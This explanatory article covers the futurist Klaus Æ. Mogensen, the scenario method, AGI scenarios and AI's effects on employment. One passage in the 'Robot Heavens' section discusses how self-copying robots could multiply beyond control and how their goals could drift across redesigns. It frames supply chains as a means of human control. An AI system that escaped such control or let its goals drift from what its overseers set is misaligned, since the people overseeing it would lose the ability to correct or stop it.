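# Klaus Æ. Mogensen on artificial general intelligence and the future of technology

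## Mogensen's career and the method of scenarios

Klaus Æ. Mogensen is a Danish futurist, editor and science fiction writer who has worked with the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies since 2001. Futurists study possible futures, mostly for companies and public bodies whose decisions take decades to have their full effect. Mogensen writes about science and technology, including artificial intelligence and spaceflight, and how they may affect society.

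According to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' profile *Klaus Æ. Mogensen*, he has a bachelor's degree in physics and astronomy from the University of Copenhagen and held jobs in several sectors before 2001, including three years as a professional writer and translator. At the institute he became science editor and writer at Scenario Magazine and a regular co-writer of its quarterly Scenario Reports. In an interview for Stack Magazines' *Scenario issue 02:2018*, editor-in-chief Morten Grønborg named four people on the magazine's core team, including Mogensen as Science & Technology Editor. Mogensen also edited and largely wrote the institute's 2004 book *Creative Man*. The 2026 staff list on the institute's *Foresight* page gives his title as "Associated Partner", though people often call him a senior futurist.

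Mogensen wrote fiction before he became a futurist. According to Project Runeberg's *Klaus Æ. Mogensen* (2001), his first book was *Dimensionspiraterne* ("The Dimension Pirates"), a 1998 science fiction novel for young readers. He has since published a short story collection and many stories in Danish magazines and anthologies, and he is the main editor of *Himmelskibet*, a magazine about science fiction and fantasy.

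The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies is an independent, non-profit think tank. According to its page *The Institute*, it was set up in 1969 on the initiative of Thorkil Kristensen, a former Danish minister and Secretary-General of the OECD. It advises organisations, teaches courses and publishes FARSIGHT, a quarterly on possible futures. The institute says its own futurists write for the quarterly alongside freelance journalists and outside experts.

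Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Usage of these terms varies, especially for AGI. In *Will computers revolt?*, Simon requires only that a system emulate the majority of human thinking tasks, not the full range.

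### How the method works

*Using the future*, a December 2020 report, is the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' fullest account of its method. Its credits list nine writers, including Mogensen, but most of the articles are unsigned. The definitions and arguments in it are therefore the institute's and cannot safely be quoted as Mogensen's own.

The work starts with megatrends, broad changes that futurists expect to continue for decades even through turbulent times. As a rule of thumb, the institute requires a megatrend to be global and to unfold with relative certainty over a long period. An ageing population is a good example, because most of the people who will be old in 2050 are already adults. But "megatrends only tell us part of the story" (Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, 2024), and the rest depends on less stable forces, typically ones that involve human decisions.

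The next step is to list the uncertainties and pick the ones that matter most. Futurists usually settle on two, give each two opposite outcomes, and cross them in a 2x2 grid. Each of the four squares is the starting point for a scenario, a coherent account of one possible future. Two is a practical limit because three uncertainties would give eight scenarios and four would give sixteen, and the futurist Jamais Cascio finds that even three to five internally consistent scenarios are significantly harder to write than one. It also helps if neither uncertainty determines the other, since otherwise one of the squares would describe an impossible world.

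The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies then writes up each square for its clients as a narrative covering politics, economics, society, technology and the environment. The last step is to ask what each scenario would require of someone who has to make a decision now.

Suppose a regional bus company has to build a depot that will be in use until about 2050 (the example is invented, not Mogensen's). The megatrend is ageing, so more passengers will have trouble with steps whatever else happens. The company's two big uncertainties are whether the law will allow driverless buses and whether office workers will commute or work from home.

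| | Most office workers commute | Most office workers stay at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buses need drivers | Rush hour: full buses at eight in the morning, and never enough drivers | Thin timetable: half-empty buses, and villages that lose their route |
| Buses drive themselves | Endless line: a small bus every few minutes, day and night | Bus on call: minibuses that fetch mostly elderly passengers from the door |

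In Rush hour, the company needs a large yard and a good canteen for the drivers. In Bus on call, it needs a small yard, many charging points and a room where a few people can monitor the fleet. Some choices, such as buying only low-floor buses, make sense in all four scenarios. An order for two hundred full-length buses pays off in Rush hour but looks bad in almost every other scenario. The company can now see which of its plans depend on a particular future, though it still does not know which future it will get.

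Mogensen (2022) uses the same grid in a signed article, *Futures for the Space Age*. He asks whether space will belong to people or to machines, and whether Earth's presence there will keep expanding or stay close to home. In "Earth Is Room Enough", people give up on space. In "Orbital Leisure", millions of people live in orbit but have no wish to go further. In "The Robot Heavens", machines explore and settle the solar system for us, and late in this century scientists use AI to help them start designing a species of sentient robots that can copy themselves. In the last scenario, humans fill the solar system and are ready to spread to the rest of the galaxy, which Mogensen compares to the metastasis of a cancer.

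The article covers only the middle of the method. Mogensen does not start from megatrends or discuss how a space agency or an investor should respond to the scenarios. That is normal for a magazine piece, but it means he uses the scenarios to explore the subject without testing anyone's plan.

### Forecasts, backcasting and the Futures Triangle

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, and it can be scored later. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on thirty of them instead of about ten, the forecaster was too sure of dry weather. Nobody can score a set of scenarios this way, because at most one of them can come true and their writer has not said which.

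Mogensen's space scenarios use many dates to give each story an order of events and a pace, but he attaches no probability to any of them. In "Earth Is Room Enough", the last human being returns from space in 2042, while in "Orbital Leisure" the first child is born in space in 2048. These events would contradict each other if they were forecasts, but they can both appear in his work because they belong to separate scenarios.

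Backcasting works in the other direction, from a stated future back to what would have to happen first. In the institute's glossary, that future is a desirable one. Suppose the bus company wants everyone over 75 to be able to reach a hospital without a car by 2050. That might require on-call buses in every village by 2045, which would require a law on driverless buses by 2040. The law would in turn require several years of trials. The company could help bring the law about by asking for a trial route this year, a step that a forecast of the law's likelihood would not identify.

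The Futures Triangle comes from Sohail Inayatullah, a professor at Tamkang University who is described in the notes to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *FARSIGHT* podcast as a pioneer in futures studies. Its corners are three forces. The push of the present is whatever is already driving change, such as bus drivers retiring faster than the company can replace them. The pull of the future is the images that attract people, which can compete, such as a town centre without cars and a self-driving car in every garage. The weight of history is what holds change back, such as roads designed for private cars and the habits of people who have always driven. A plausible future has to make sense under all three. The triangle is useful mainly as a check on enthusiasm, since people who write about new technology tend to say much more about push and pull than about weight.

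The phrase "weights of history" in the institute's glossary comes from Inayatullah, but Mogensen is not known to have used the futures triangle in any signed text.

### Wild cards, failed predictions and science fiction

A wild card is an event that is hard to predict, happens quickly and has large consequences. The institute has worked with the idea since at least 1990, and in 1992 it published a report on it with the French firm BIPE Conseil and the American Institute for the Future. The unsigned article on wild cards in *Using the future* lists penicillin, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the COVID-19 pandemic among past examples. Its possible future wild cards include a breakthrough in fusion power, a global stock market collapse and "Superhuman AI develops consciousness".

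The article argues that wild cards deserve serious attention because, although any given one is unlikely within ten years, at least one is very likely to occur. This is true if the list is long enough. With twenty independent events, each with a 5% chance per decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With fifty it is 92%. An organisation therefore gains more from asking whether it would survive each wild card than from betting on a particular one. Wild cards can also be used in backcasting, as the event that sets the world on the path to a scenario that would otherwise seem far-fetched.

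Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, points out that many examples of wild cards in the literature do not fit the usual definition, and distinguishes rapid changes from gradual ones that people failed to notice. If AI systems improve gradually and in public, a very capable one would hardly count as a wild card, even if it surprises people who were not paying attention. AI consciousness may be different, because there is no agreed way to see it coming.

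No signed article by Mogensen on failed predictions is known, but the institute has written about them. FARSIGHT's *The Prediction Problem* uses the Swedish navy as a cautionary tale. In 1830 the navy planted more than 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to build ships from. The trees were ready in the 1970s, long after shipbuilders had switched to iron and steel. Although the navy was right about how oaks grow, it wrongly assumed that nothing else would change.

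Technology forecasts are more often too early than too late. An article on biases in *Using the future* recalls that President George W. Bush expected hydrogen cars to compete with ordinary ones by 2010. In 2020 there were fewer than 20,000 of them on the world's roads. The article advises forecasters who suspect they are being optimistic to add two, five, ten or even twenty years to their estimates. Later in the report, in an article on how futurists can use AI, the institute's writers remark that AI with human-level foresight would amount to AGI, and that this "might arrive faster than we would imagine". Both warnings are reasonable, but they point in opposite directions, and the report gives no rule for choosing between them.

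The method uses science fiction as source material and as an exercise. FARSIGHT's *Science Fiction as a Futurist Tool* describes a workshop in which participants take one trend or technology, imagine the best and worst societies that could grow out of it, and work out the steps that would lead to each. They then ask whether the utopia has a catch, and whether the dystopia is frightening for a good reason or only offends old habits. A story does not have to be realistic to be useful. The popularity of *The Terminator* is evidence that people today fear technology running out of control. It is not evidence about robots, which may never decide to take over the world as they do in the film.

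The piece has no confirmed byline, so it cannot be credited to Mogensen, though he knows the genre better than most futurists. His own scenarios refer to science fiction. "Earth Is Room Enough" is also the title of a book of stories by Isaac Asimov, and the first child born in orbit is called Leia Leeloo Barbarella Wilson, after the heroines of three science fiction films. Nikolova (2021), in *The Science Fiction – Futures Studies Dialogue*, describes futurists as using such stories to widen their horizon, find ideas and communicate. The jokes in Mogensen's scenarios mostly help him communicate. They make the scenarios easy to remember, though a vivid story can also seem more likely than it is.

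### Can a scenario be wrong?

The main objection to the scenario method is that a scenario without a probability is very hard to prove wrong, so a critic may fairly ask what it tells anyone. "Orbital Leisure" opens with the Gateway Foundation's announced plan for a space hotel for 440 people by 2027. If there is no hotel by then, Mogensen can move the date and keep the scenario, and if people never live in orbit, he can point to the other three squares.

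Futurists reply that the critic is wrong to ask for forecasts. Spitz (2024) argues in *Why shifting from prediction to foresight can help us plan for future disruption* that scenarios are an alternative to prediction, and that they matter most because they let people prepare. The economist Anton Korinek (2023) argues that because world-renowned experts disagree starkly about how far AI will go, it would be unwise to plan for a single outcome, and governments should work through a range of scenarios from business as usual to AGI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the scenarios in *The future of AI* partly for their variety, so that officials could test a policy against each one and see where it fails. Experts' predictions also tend to fare poorly, Avin (2024) writes, because of biases, partial perspectives, nonlinear trends and feedback that nobody sees.

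This answer is good but incomplete. A fire drill can be worthwhile even if the building never burns down, but preparing costs money, so whether to do it depends on how likely the event is. Suppose the bus company can lay heavy power cables under its new yard now for 2 million kroner, or dig up the yard later for 10 million if driverless buses arrive. Ignoring interest, laying the cables now is worth it only if the chance of needing them is above 20%. The company can learn from the four scenarios that it has this choice, but not whether the chance is above 20%. If the managers lay the cables now, they are implicitly forecasting that it is.

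FARSIGHT's *The Prediction Problem* concedes that some scenarios are more plausible than others, and that it is partly the futurist's job to judge which, whenever possible. Mogensen does not do this in the space article. He describes four ways the next century could go, but does not say whether he thinks the robots or the colonists have the better chance.

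## Scenarios for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Searches have turned up no signed text by Mogensen on AGI, superintelligence or the technological singularity, the point at which self-improving machines would change the world faster than people could follow. Back issues of FARSIGHT and Scenario Magazine may hold one. Without such a text, there is no basis for attributing to Mogensen a definition of AGI, a date for its arrival, or a view on risks such as misuse or loss of human control.

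The closest scenario in Mogensen's signed work is "The Robot Heavens", in which scientists late in this century use AI as a research tool to start designing sentient, self-copying robots. Mogensen was writing about space, so it would be unfair to read the scenario as his considered view of superintelligence, but it contains a chain of testable claims about AI.

### "The Robot Heavens", link by link

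The chain starts with machines taking over space travel. Mogensen takes this from the grid, so it is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because a robot needs no air or food and does not have to return to Earth.

Machines that settle distant places would have to work without supervision because signals take too long to reach them. A radio signal takes between about 33 and 54 minutes to travel between Earth and Jupiter. If an operator on Earth sees a drill start to slip and orders it to stop, the order will arrive more than an hour after the slip began. But a robot can work independently without having general intelligence. One that can deal with every fault in an ice mine does not need to be able to draft a contract or diagnose an illness. Settlers do run into problems that nobody planned for, so the robots would have to come closer to AGI the more varied their work is and the less of the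 settlement people can design in advance.

The date for the next step, AI that helps scientists design better machines, looks late. By December 2026, AI systems were already doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI laboratories. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, write that human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and ask what would follow on the way from AGI to superintelligence. If the laboratories come anywhere near their target, AI will be able to do the scientists' part of the work in "The Robot Heavens" long before the end of the century. Scientists would be just starting on such robots that late only if AI progress slowed a great deal, people deliberately held the machines back, or the robots were much harder to design than other things.

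They may well be harder. A robot that copies itself completely has to mine and refine its own materials and make its own computer chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories on Earth. Intelligence would help, but somebody or something would still have to build those factories.

A cheaper design would have the robots make their own frames and motors but get their electronics, which weigh little, from Earth. This would also solve much of the control problem, because people could stop the robots from multiplying by stopping the shipments. They couldn't do this with robots that make everything themselves. If each robot builds one copy a year, a single robot becomes 1,024 in ten years and more than a million in twenty. The robots' supply chain therefore matters at least as much for keeping control of them as their intelligence does.

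Sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, is the weakest step in the scenario because no earlier step requires it. A mining robot has to detect damage to its arm, but it is not obvious that it has to feel pain. If experience comes with ability, the robots that settled the solar system may have been sentient for decades before scientists set out to design sentient ones. Otherwise, the scientists need a separate reason to add sentience and a way to tell whether they have succeeded.

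The robots' goals could also change from one generation to the next. Computers are good at exact copying, so copying errors are probably a minor worry. Redesign is more dangerous. A robot built for the Moon would need changes before it could work on a moon of Saturn, and if robots make those changes themselves, their goals could shift with each redesign. If the chance of a shift were 1% per redesign, the chance that the original goals would survive a hundred redesigns in a row would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The 1% figure is invented, but the calculation illustrates why one successful test of the first robot would not be enough.

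### What the institute's other futurists say

Two of Mogensen's colleagues at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies have spoken about AI more directly. In FARSIGHT's *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, Bugge Holm Hansen, who heads the institute's work on technology, says of AI that futurists should help societies prepare for "all its possible directions" rather than try to predict where it is going. Sofie Hvitved, who heads its work on media, complains that people in the public debate take extreme positions, treating AI as either a silver bullet or an existential risk. Neither gives a date for AGI.

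Hansen is most worried about power. He thinks a handful of private companies now control much of AI's development, with little transparency or democratic oversight, and that they benefit from the myth that technology evolves outside politics. For him, asking what else AI could become is therefore a way of asking who else could control it. This concern is serious and does not depend on AGI, because a company could gain a great deal of power from AI that falls well short of it.

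Hvitved's main worry is that fear will lead people to believe, falsely, that heavy regulation can stop AI development, and that they will then not take part in building it. This is hard to reconcile with Hansen's rule against predicting, because calling the belief false means forecasting that such regulation would fail. Somebody who wants to prepare for every possible direction should presumably also prepare for the one where regulation works. The slip is easy to make because it is very difficult to give advice about AI without forecasting something.

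Hansen also asks whether AI trained on existing knowledge can help people imagine new futures or only reinforces existing narratives. Such AI can sometimes go beyond what it was trained on. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models generate computer programs and automatic tests select the best ones, found a way to multiply two 4x4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Hansen's worry still has some force for futures studies, however, because a computer can check a multiplication method immediately, but nobody can check a story about 2060 until that year arrives. An AI system that writes such stories therefore has no similar test of which surprising ideas are good.

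In *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight*, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies says it surveyed members of its Foresight Practitioners Network about their knowledge of AGI, how prepared their organisations were, and how futurists should deal with the uncertainty. Hansen, Hvitved and David Jonker, who heads a research centre at the software company SAP, then discussed the findings in a roundtable. Mogensen is not among the named participants. The institute's introduction to the roundtable gives no results. Any figures would need careful reading, because people join the network by buying a partnership with the institute and are likely to think better of foresight than most managers do.

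The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies released several episodes on AI in its FARSIGHT podcast between January and October 2025, including an interview with the researcher Anders Sandberg about existential risks from AI. None of the episodes from those months credits Mogensen as author, host or guest either.

### Predicting AGI or preparing for it

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors did what Hansen advises against. The scenario has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They invited readers to argue with them and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

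In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published, meaning the single most likely one. A modal year can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 10% in 2028, 8% in 2029, and 6% in each of the next two years. The modal year is 2027, but there is an 85% chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never, and the total probability does not reach 50% until the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will be fairly weak evidence against such a forecast.

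Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. But detail also lets readers see early on where the story is going wrong. AI's growing role in AI research fits *AI 2027* so far, because its plot depends on AI systems helping to build their successors faster, whereas nobody can check "The Robot Heavens" in this way for decades.

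In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wanted to help officials choose policies by considering several possible futures. The web version, *Advanced AI possible futures*, gives each scenario two endings and a list of assumptions. The researchers consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which resembles Mogensen's 2x2 grid but handles more uncertainties. The analyst lists many uncertainties, gives each a few possible outcomes, and removes combinations that contradict themselves, such as AI stalling in 2026 and running every laboratory by 2030. Ten uncertainties with three outcomes each would give 59,049 combinations, compared with four in Mogensen's grid. This avoids reducing the future of AI to two questions, but someone still has to choose five scenarios from thousands of combinations. The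 Centre acknowledges this by describing its method as a mix of structured tools and expert judgment, and it does not claim that others could replicate it.

The think tank also warns that rapid feedback loops in AI development make long-range scenario planning harder. This is a particular problem for Mogensen's kind of grid, because AI that speeds up research could affect both uncertainties in almost any pair and so link them. In the space article, very capable AI would improve robots, which favours the machines, but it might also make rockets and life support cheaper, which would help people follow them.

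Listing a scenario's assumptions makes it easier to check, even if the scenario has no probability attached. In the think tank's "Plateau" scenario, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Developments in 2026 are evidence against an early plateau. AI has succeeded in mathematics, and although proving theorems could be a narrow skill, general-purpose models now also write most of the leading laboratories' code. AI could still level off later, short of AGI, but an official who used "Plateau" to test a policy in 2025 should now give it less weight.

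## Automation, jobs and generative AI

Mogensen edited *Creative Man* (2004) and wrote most of it, so it should be the best guide to his early views on machines and creative work, but no account of its arguments about automation has been found. There are also no known later signed articles or interviews in which he discusses jobs, basic income or generative AI. It is therefore unclear whether he has forecast which jobs will disappear or whether his views have changed.

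According to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, he also co-wrote the 2011 book *Modkultur – fra underground til bundlinje* ("Counterculture: from underground to bottom line") with Katrine K. Pedersen. Judging by the title, it is about how businesses profit from subcultures.

In Mogensen's known signed work, machines take over only one occupation, the astronaut's, and only in one of his four space scenarios. Josh Sims was firmer in "Farewell to the Astronaut?", a January 2024 article in the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *FARSIGHT Reads* series, which holds that human missions will always be needed, however good robots and AI become. Whether he is right depends on why people send astronauts into space. If the purpose is to bring back rocks, a cheaper robot can replace them, but not if people want somebody to stand on Mars. Many jobs on Earth also combine practical tasks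 with a need for human presence. A night nurse checks the drip and keeps a frightened patient company, and a machine that takes over the first task may leave the second untouched.

### Writers, artists and free content

Well before generative AI, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies was worrying about how writers and musicians would earn a living. It published its members' report *Anarconomy* in September 2009. According to the institute's description, reproduced on GNOSS's *Anarconomy* page, free content and services were flourishing on the internet because users made and distributed them themselves. The institute's *Out of Control* (2010) addressed how anyone makes money in such a market. Mogensen regularly co-wrote the institute's quarterly reports and may have worked on these two, but he has no known credit on either.

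The first report predicted that autonomous networks, some of them illegal, would govern the creation of knowledge and digital services. Presnall (2010), in *'Anarconomy' and the News Industry*, thought it assembled the arguments for knowledge as a public good well, but complained that it belittled intellectual property with "straw man arguments". Later developments give a different reason to doubt the report. Generative AI has made text and images very cheap, which is consistent with the report, but volunteers have not taken over, and a few companies own the strongest models.

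Generative AI also threatens writers' income in a way that piracy did not. Piracy depends on existing books that people want to read, whereas a language model can write a new thriller for a reader who would otherwise have bought one. Copyright protects particular works, so a novelist can act against a copy of her book but usually not against a different book in the same genre. Whether a company may train a model on her books without permission is a separate dispute, and even if she won a fee, she might not regain the readers she had lost.

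The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies has since devoted a whole issue of FARSIGHT to the subject. According to the blurb for the institute's *The Generative Future*, generative AI seems to be changing "everything (and everyone)". In a podcast version of an article from spring 2025, Sofie Hvitved asked Matthieu Lorrain, a creative lead at Google DeepMind, about the role of human creators. The introduction describes the tools as letting stories and images flow seamlessly from one format to another, but gives little indication of who gets paid. If a novel can become a film and a game at low cost, the novelist may earn more, while the illustrators and animators who would have made the conversion earn less.

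In "Too Much Information", from April 2025, Casper Skovgaard Petersen asks whether generative AI is a uniquely profound threat to thinking. Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and people have raised similar alarms about each new medium since. The earlier false alarms are some comfort, but people in ancient Athens still had to think of an argument before writing it down, while a student can now hand in an AI-generated argument without thinking it through.

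The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' podcast is a small example of generative AI at work. Two of the twenty narrated pieces it released between October 2023 and May 2024 credit ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, compared with ten of the eleven narrated articles it released from January to September 2025. The exception is "Too Much Information", which Petersen read himself. The credits still name a person, usually August Leo Liljenberg, an editor at the institute. AI seems to have taken over much of the narration without anybody losing their job, and has presumably saved an editor some hours. If anyone has lost out, it is a freelance narrator whom the institute might otherwise have hired, and who would not be counted in any layoff figures.

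### Tasks, pay and what to do about it

Even when automation removes only some of a worker's tasks, it can change what the job pays. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks were left with the difficult work, so fewer people could do the job and it paid better. Inventory clerks lost much of the work that required expertise, which meant more people could do the job and it paid less.

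The effect of AI on a job therefore depends on which tasks it takes over, as well as how many. Suppose a translator spends most of the day on first drafts and the rest on legal wording that has to be exactly right. If AI writes the drafts, the translator becomes a legal specialist and may be able to charge more per hour, though fewer translators may be needed. If AI also takes over the legal wording and the translator only checks that the pages are in order, almost anyone can compete for the work. The same occupation could go through both stages within a few years.

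The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies leaves open, on its unsigned page about work, whether automation will destroy more jobs than it creates. Its other writers have discussed some of the proposed remedies. In "Free From Work" (October 2023), Sims discusses job automation alongside shorter working weeks and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and asks why people still think of work as virtuous. Two months later, Owen Savage considered what leisure would mean in a world that needed much less work.

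If machines reduce the necessary work by a fifth, cutting the five-day week to four days is an attractive alternative to leaving a fifth of workers without a job. But automation doesn't remove a fifth of every job, and an unemployed translator can't cover a surgeon's day off. Basic income avoids this problem because nobody has to be matched to a job, but somebody has to pay for it. A small country such as Denmark may find it hard to tax the gains from automation if much of the money goes to AI companies abroad.

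### "Dario World"

The institute's most detailed treatment of AI and jobs is "Dario World", an article in issue 18 of FARSIGHT (June 2026). It has no byline, so it is unclear whether Mogensen wrote it. The title refers to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told Axios in 2025 that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

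In *Recent Research on AI Effects on Employment and Work*, de Valence finds forecasts ranging from a jobs apocalypse to gradual adoption with low unemployment, and thinks technology companies' self-serving promotion clouds the picture. The FARSIGHT writers note that Amodei's company depends on continuous investment, which gives him a reason to make AI sound powerful. They quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks Amodei knows nothing about how technological revolutions affect employment and recommends listening to economists rather than to either of them. LeCun also has a stake, since he founded a laboratory developing a rival kind of AI.

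The writers assume for the sake of argument that Amodei is right and backcast from there. This is unusual because the institute's backcasting normally starts from a future that people want.

The article's 2030 scenario is set at an invented French insurer, Prévoyance Industrielle de France, whose chief executive, Christine Durand, walks through a half-empty office. Some of the preconditions already existed when the article came out. The pandemic had moved office work onto digital tools, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had pushed the European Commission towards faster adoption of AI. The rest is fiction. France gives tax deductions for computing power, and has its own AI laboratories and plenty of nuclear electricity. The insurer makes AI training compulsory, uses AI agents across the business and, in 2026, stops hiring.

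The company stops hiring because French law makes dismissals slow and expensive. Graduates are hurt most. The state cuts university places in favour of technical schools, and helps people near the end of their careers move into teaching, nurseries and hospitals. Many of them are happier after the move, but unemployment rises, the economy slows and the national debt grows. The company keeps its turnover steady with far fewer staff, and Durand expects a machine to take her own job soon.

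If a company freezes hiring and 10% of its staff leave each year, it will be 34% smaller after four years. To halve its staff in that time, it would have to lose about 16% a year. If every insurer in Paris stops hiring, fewer people will leave, because they have nowhere to go. If 5% leave each year, the company shrinks by only 19% in four years.

Entry-level jobs disappear much faster. By 2030, the last juniors the company hired before the freeze have at least four years' experience, so it has no beginners left. If half of all employers did the same, they could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs without dismissing anyone. This part of Amodei's warning could more easily come true than the story suggests.

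The unemployment half is harder, and here the article misstates the prediction. It quotes Amodei correctly at the start, but its scenario omits "entry-level" and supposes that AI eliminates 50% of white-collar jobs. In an imaginary labour force of 100 people, 4 are unemployed and 50 have office jobs, 10 of them entry-level. Unemployment rises to 9% if half the entry-level workers lose their jobs and find no other work, and to 29% if half of all the office workers do. Amodei's range of 10–20% falls between the two, so he must be expecting either losses well beyond entry-level jobs or a wider slump.

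The writers conclude that the scenario collapses unless the government is fast and coherent, citizens do not revolt, and the labour market absorbs the shock gradually. They also argue that much office work depends on trust, knowledge of the organisation and skills that nobody has written down. A good insurance manager, for example, knows which client needs a phone call instead of an email. That part of the argument holds up well, but another of their examples, planning how to merge old computer systems with new software, looks less convincing because AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

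The backcast is a good test of this particular story but a weak test of Amodei's prediction, because an outcome can be fairly likely even if each route to it is unlikely, as long as there are enough routes. Twenty routes with a 1% chance each would give a total of 20% if no two could happen together. For example, an employer in a country with weak job protection could dismiss people without a hiring freeze or a French industrial policy, and new companies could start with very few staff and take customers from old ones. Showing that Amodei is wrong would require finding an obstacle that blocks most of the routes, and slow adoption by organisations is probably the best candidate.

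### What employment figures show so far

"Dario World" reports that white-collar employment in the United States kept rising over the previous three years, except in routine back-office roles. Employment rose by about 7% for software developers, 10% for radiologists, 21% for paralegals and almost 60% for "business operations specialists, all other". The last figure deserves some caution, because a catch-all category can grow when employers invent new job titles. The others are strong evidence against a general collapse, but they don't separate newcomers, the subject of Amodei's warning, from people with twenty years' experience.

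Studies that separate workers by age find more signs of harm. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A relative gap like this can combine losses in one group with growth in another, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed workers lost their jobs. In an invented example, if employment fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed group and rose from 100 to 110 in the comparison group, the gap would be 19%, though the exposed group had shrunk by only 11%.

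France is the most interesting case because "Dario World" is set there. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The early years of a hiring freeze would look like this, so the finding is consistent with what happens at Durand's company, but the effect is far smaller than in the scenario.

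Aarhus University's research brief *AI og effekten på jobs kompetencekrav og løn*, which puts a German study of tasks, skills and wages into a Danish context, describes a similar split. ChatGPT has not reduced the total number of jobs, but employment of young people in highly exposed occupations has fallen significantly, while employment of people over 50 in exposed occupations has risen. According to the brief, a mismatch between tasks, skills and pay is a bigger risk than job loss, and it recommends continuing education. That is sensible for people who already have jobs, but it does less for graduates who can't get hired, since people over 50 learned much of what they know by starting out as beginners at work.

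In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). It found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must therefore explain at least part of the decline. A weak economy would explain it, because nervous employers usually stop hiring before they start dismissing people, and young people depend on hiring more than anyone else.

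The Canadian result does not refute the American and French ones, which both found a difference between more and less exposed jobs. But that difference could have other causes. Many exposed jobs, for example, are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. AI has probably begun to make it harder for young people to get some office jobs, but how much it has contributed is still uncertain. In Denmark, the sociologist Christian Lyhne Ibsen told the University Post, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, that AI could accelerate the transformation of the whole labour market "exponentially", though none of these studies has found change that fast.

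AI's ability to do paid work has risen fast. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

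An agent that fails more than half the time can still take work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges 1,000 kroner for a project, while an AI attempt costs 50 kroner and checking the result costs 100. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, a client who tries it first and hires the freelancer only when it fails spends 1,125 kroner on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At a 41.3% success rate, the average falls to 737 kroner. With these invented prices, trying AI first saves money if it succeeds more than 15% of the time, a rate the best agents passed in a little over a year.

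The index leaves out much of what employees do, including phone calls and arguments about what the client wants. Employers also need time to reorganise, so the employment figures for 2026 mostly reflect decisions made when AI agents were much less capable. Amodei's five years run until 2030, and it is too early to tell from the figures whether hiring will follow the index a year or two later or whether the work it leaves out will keep people employed.
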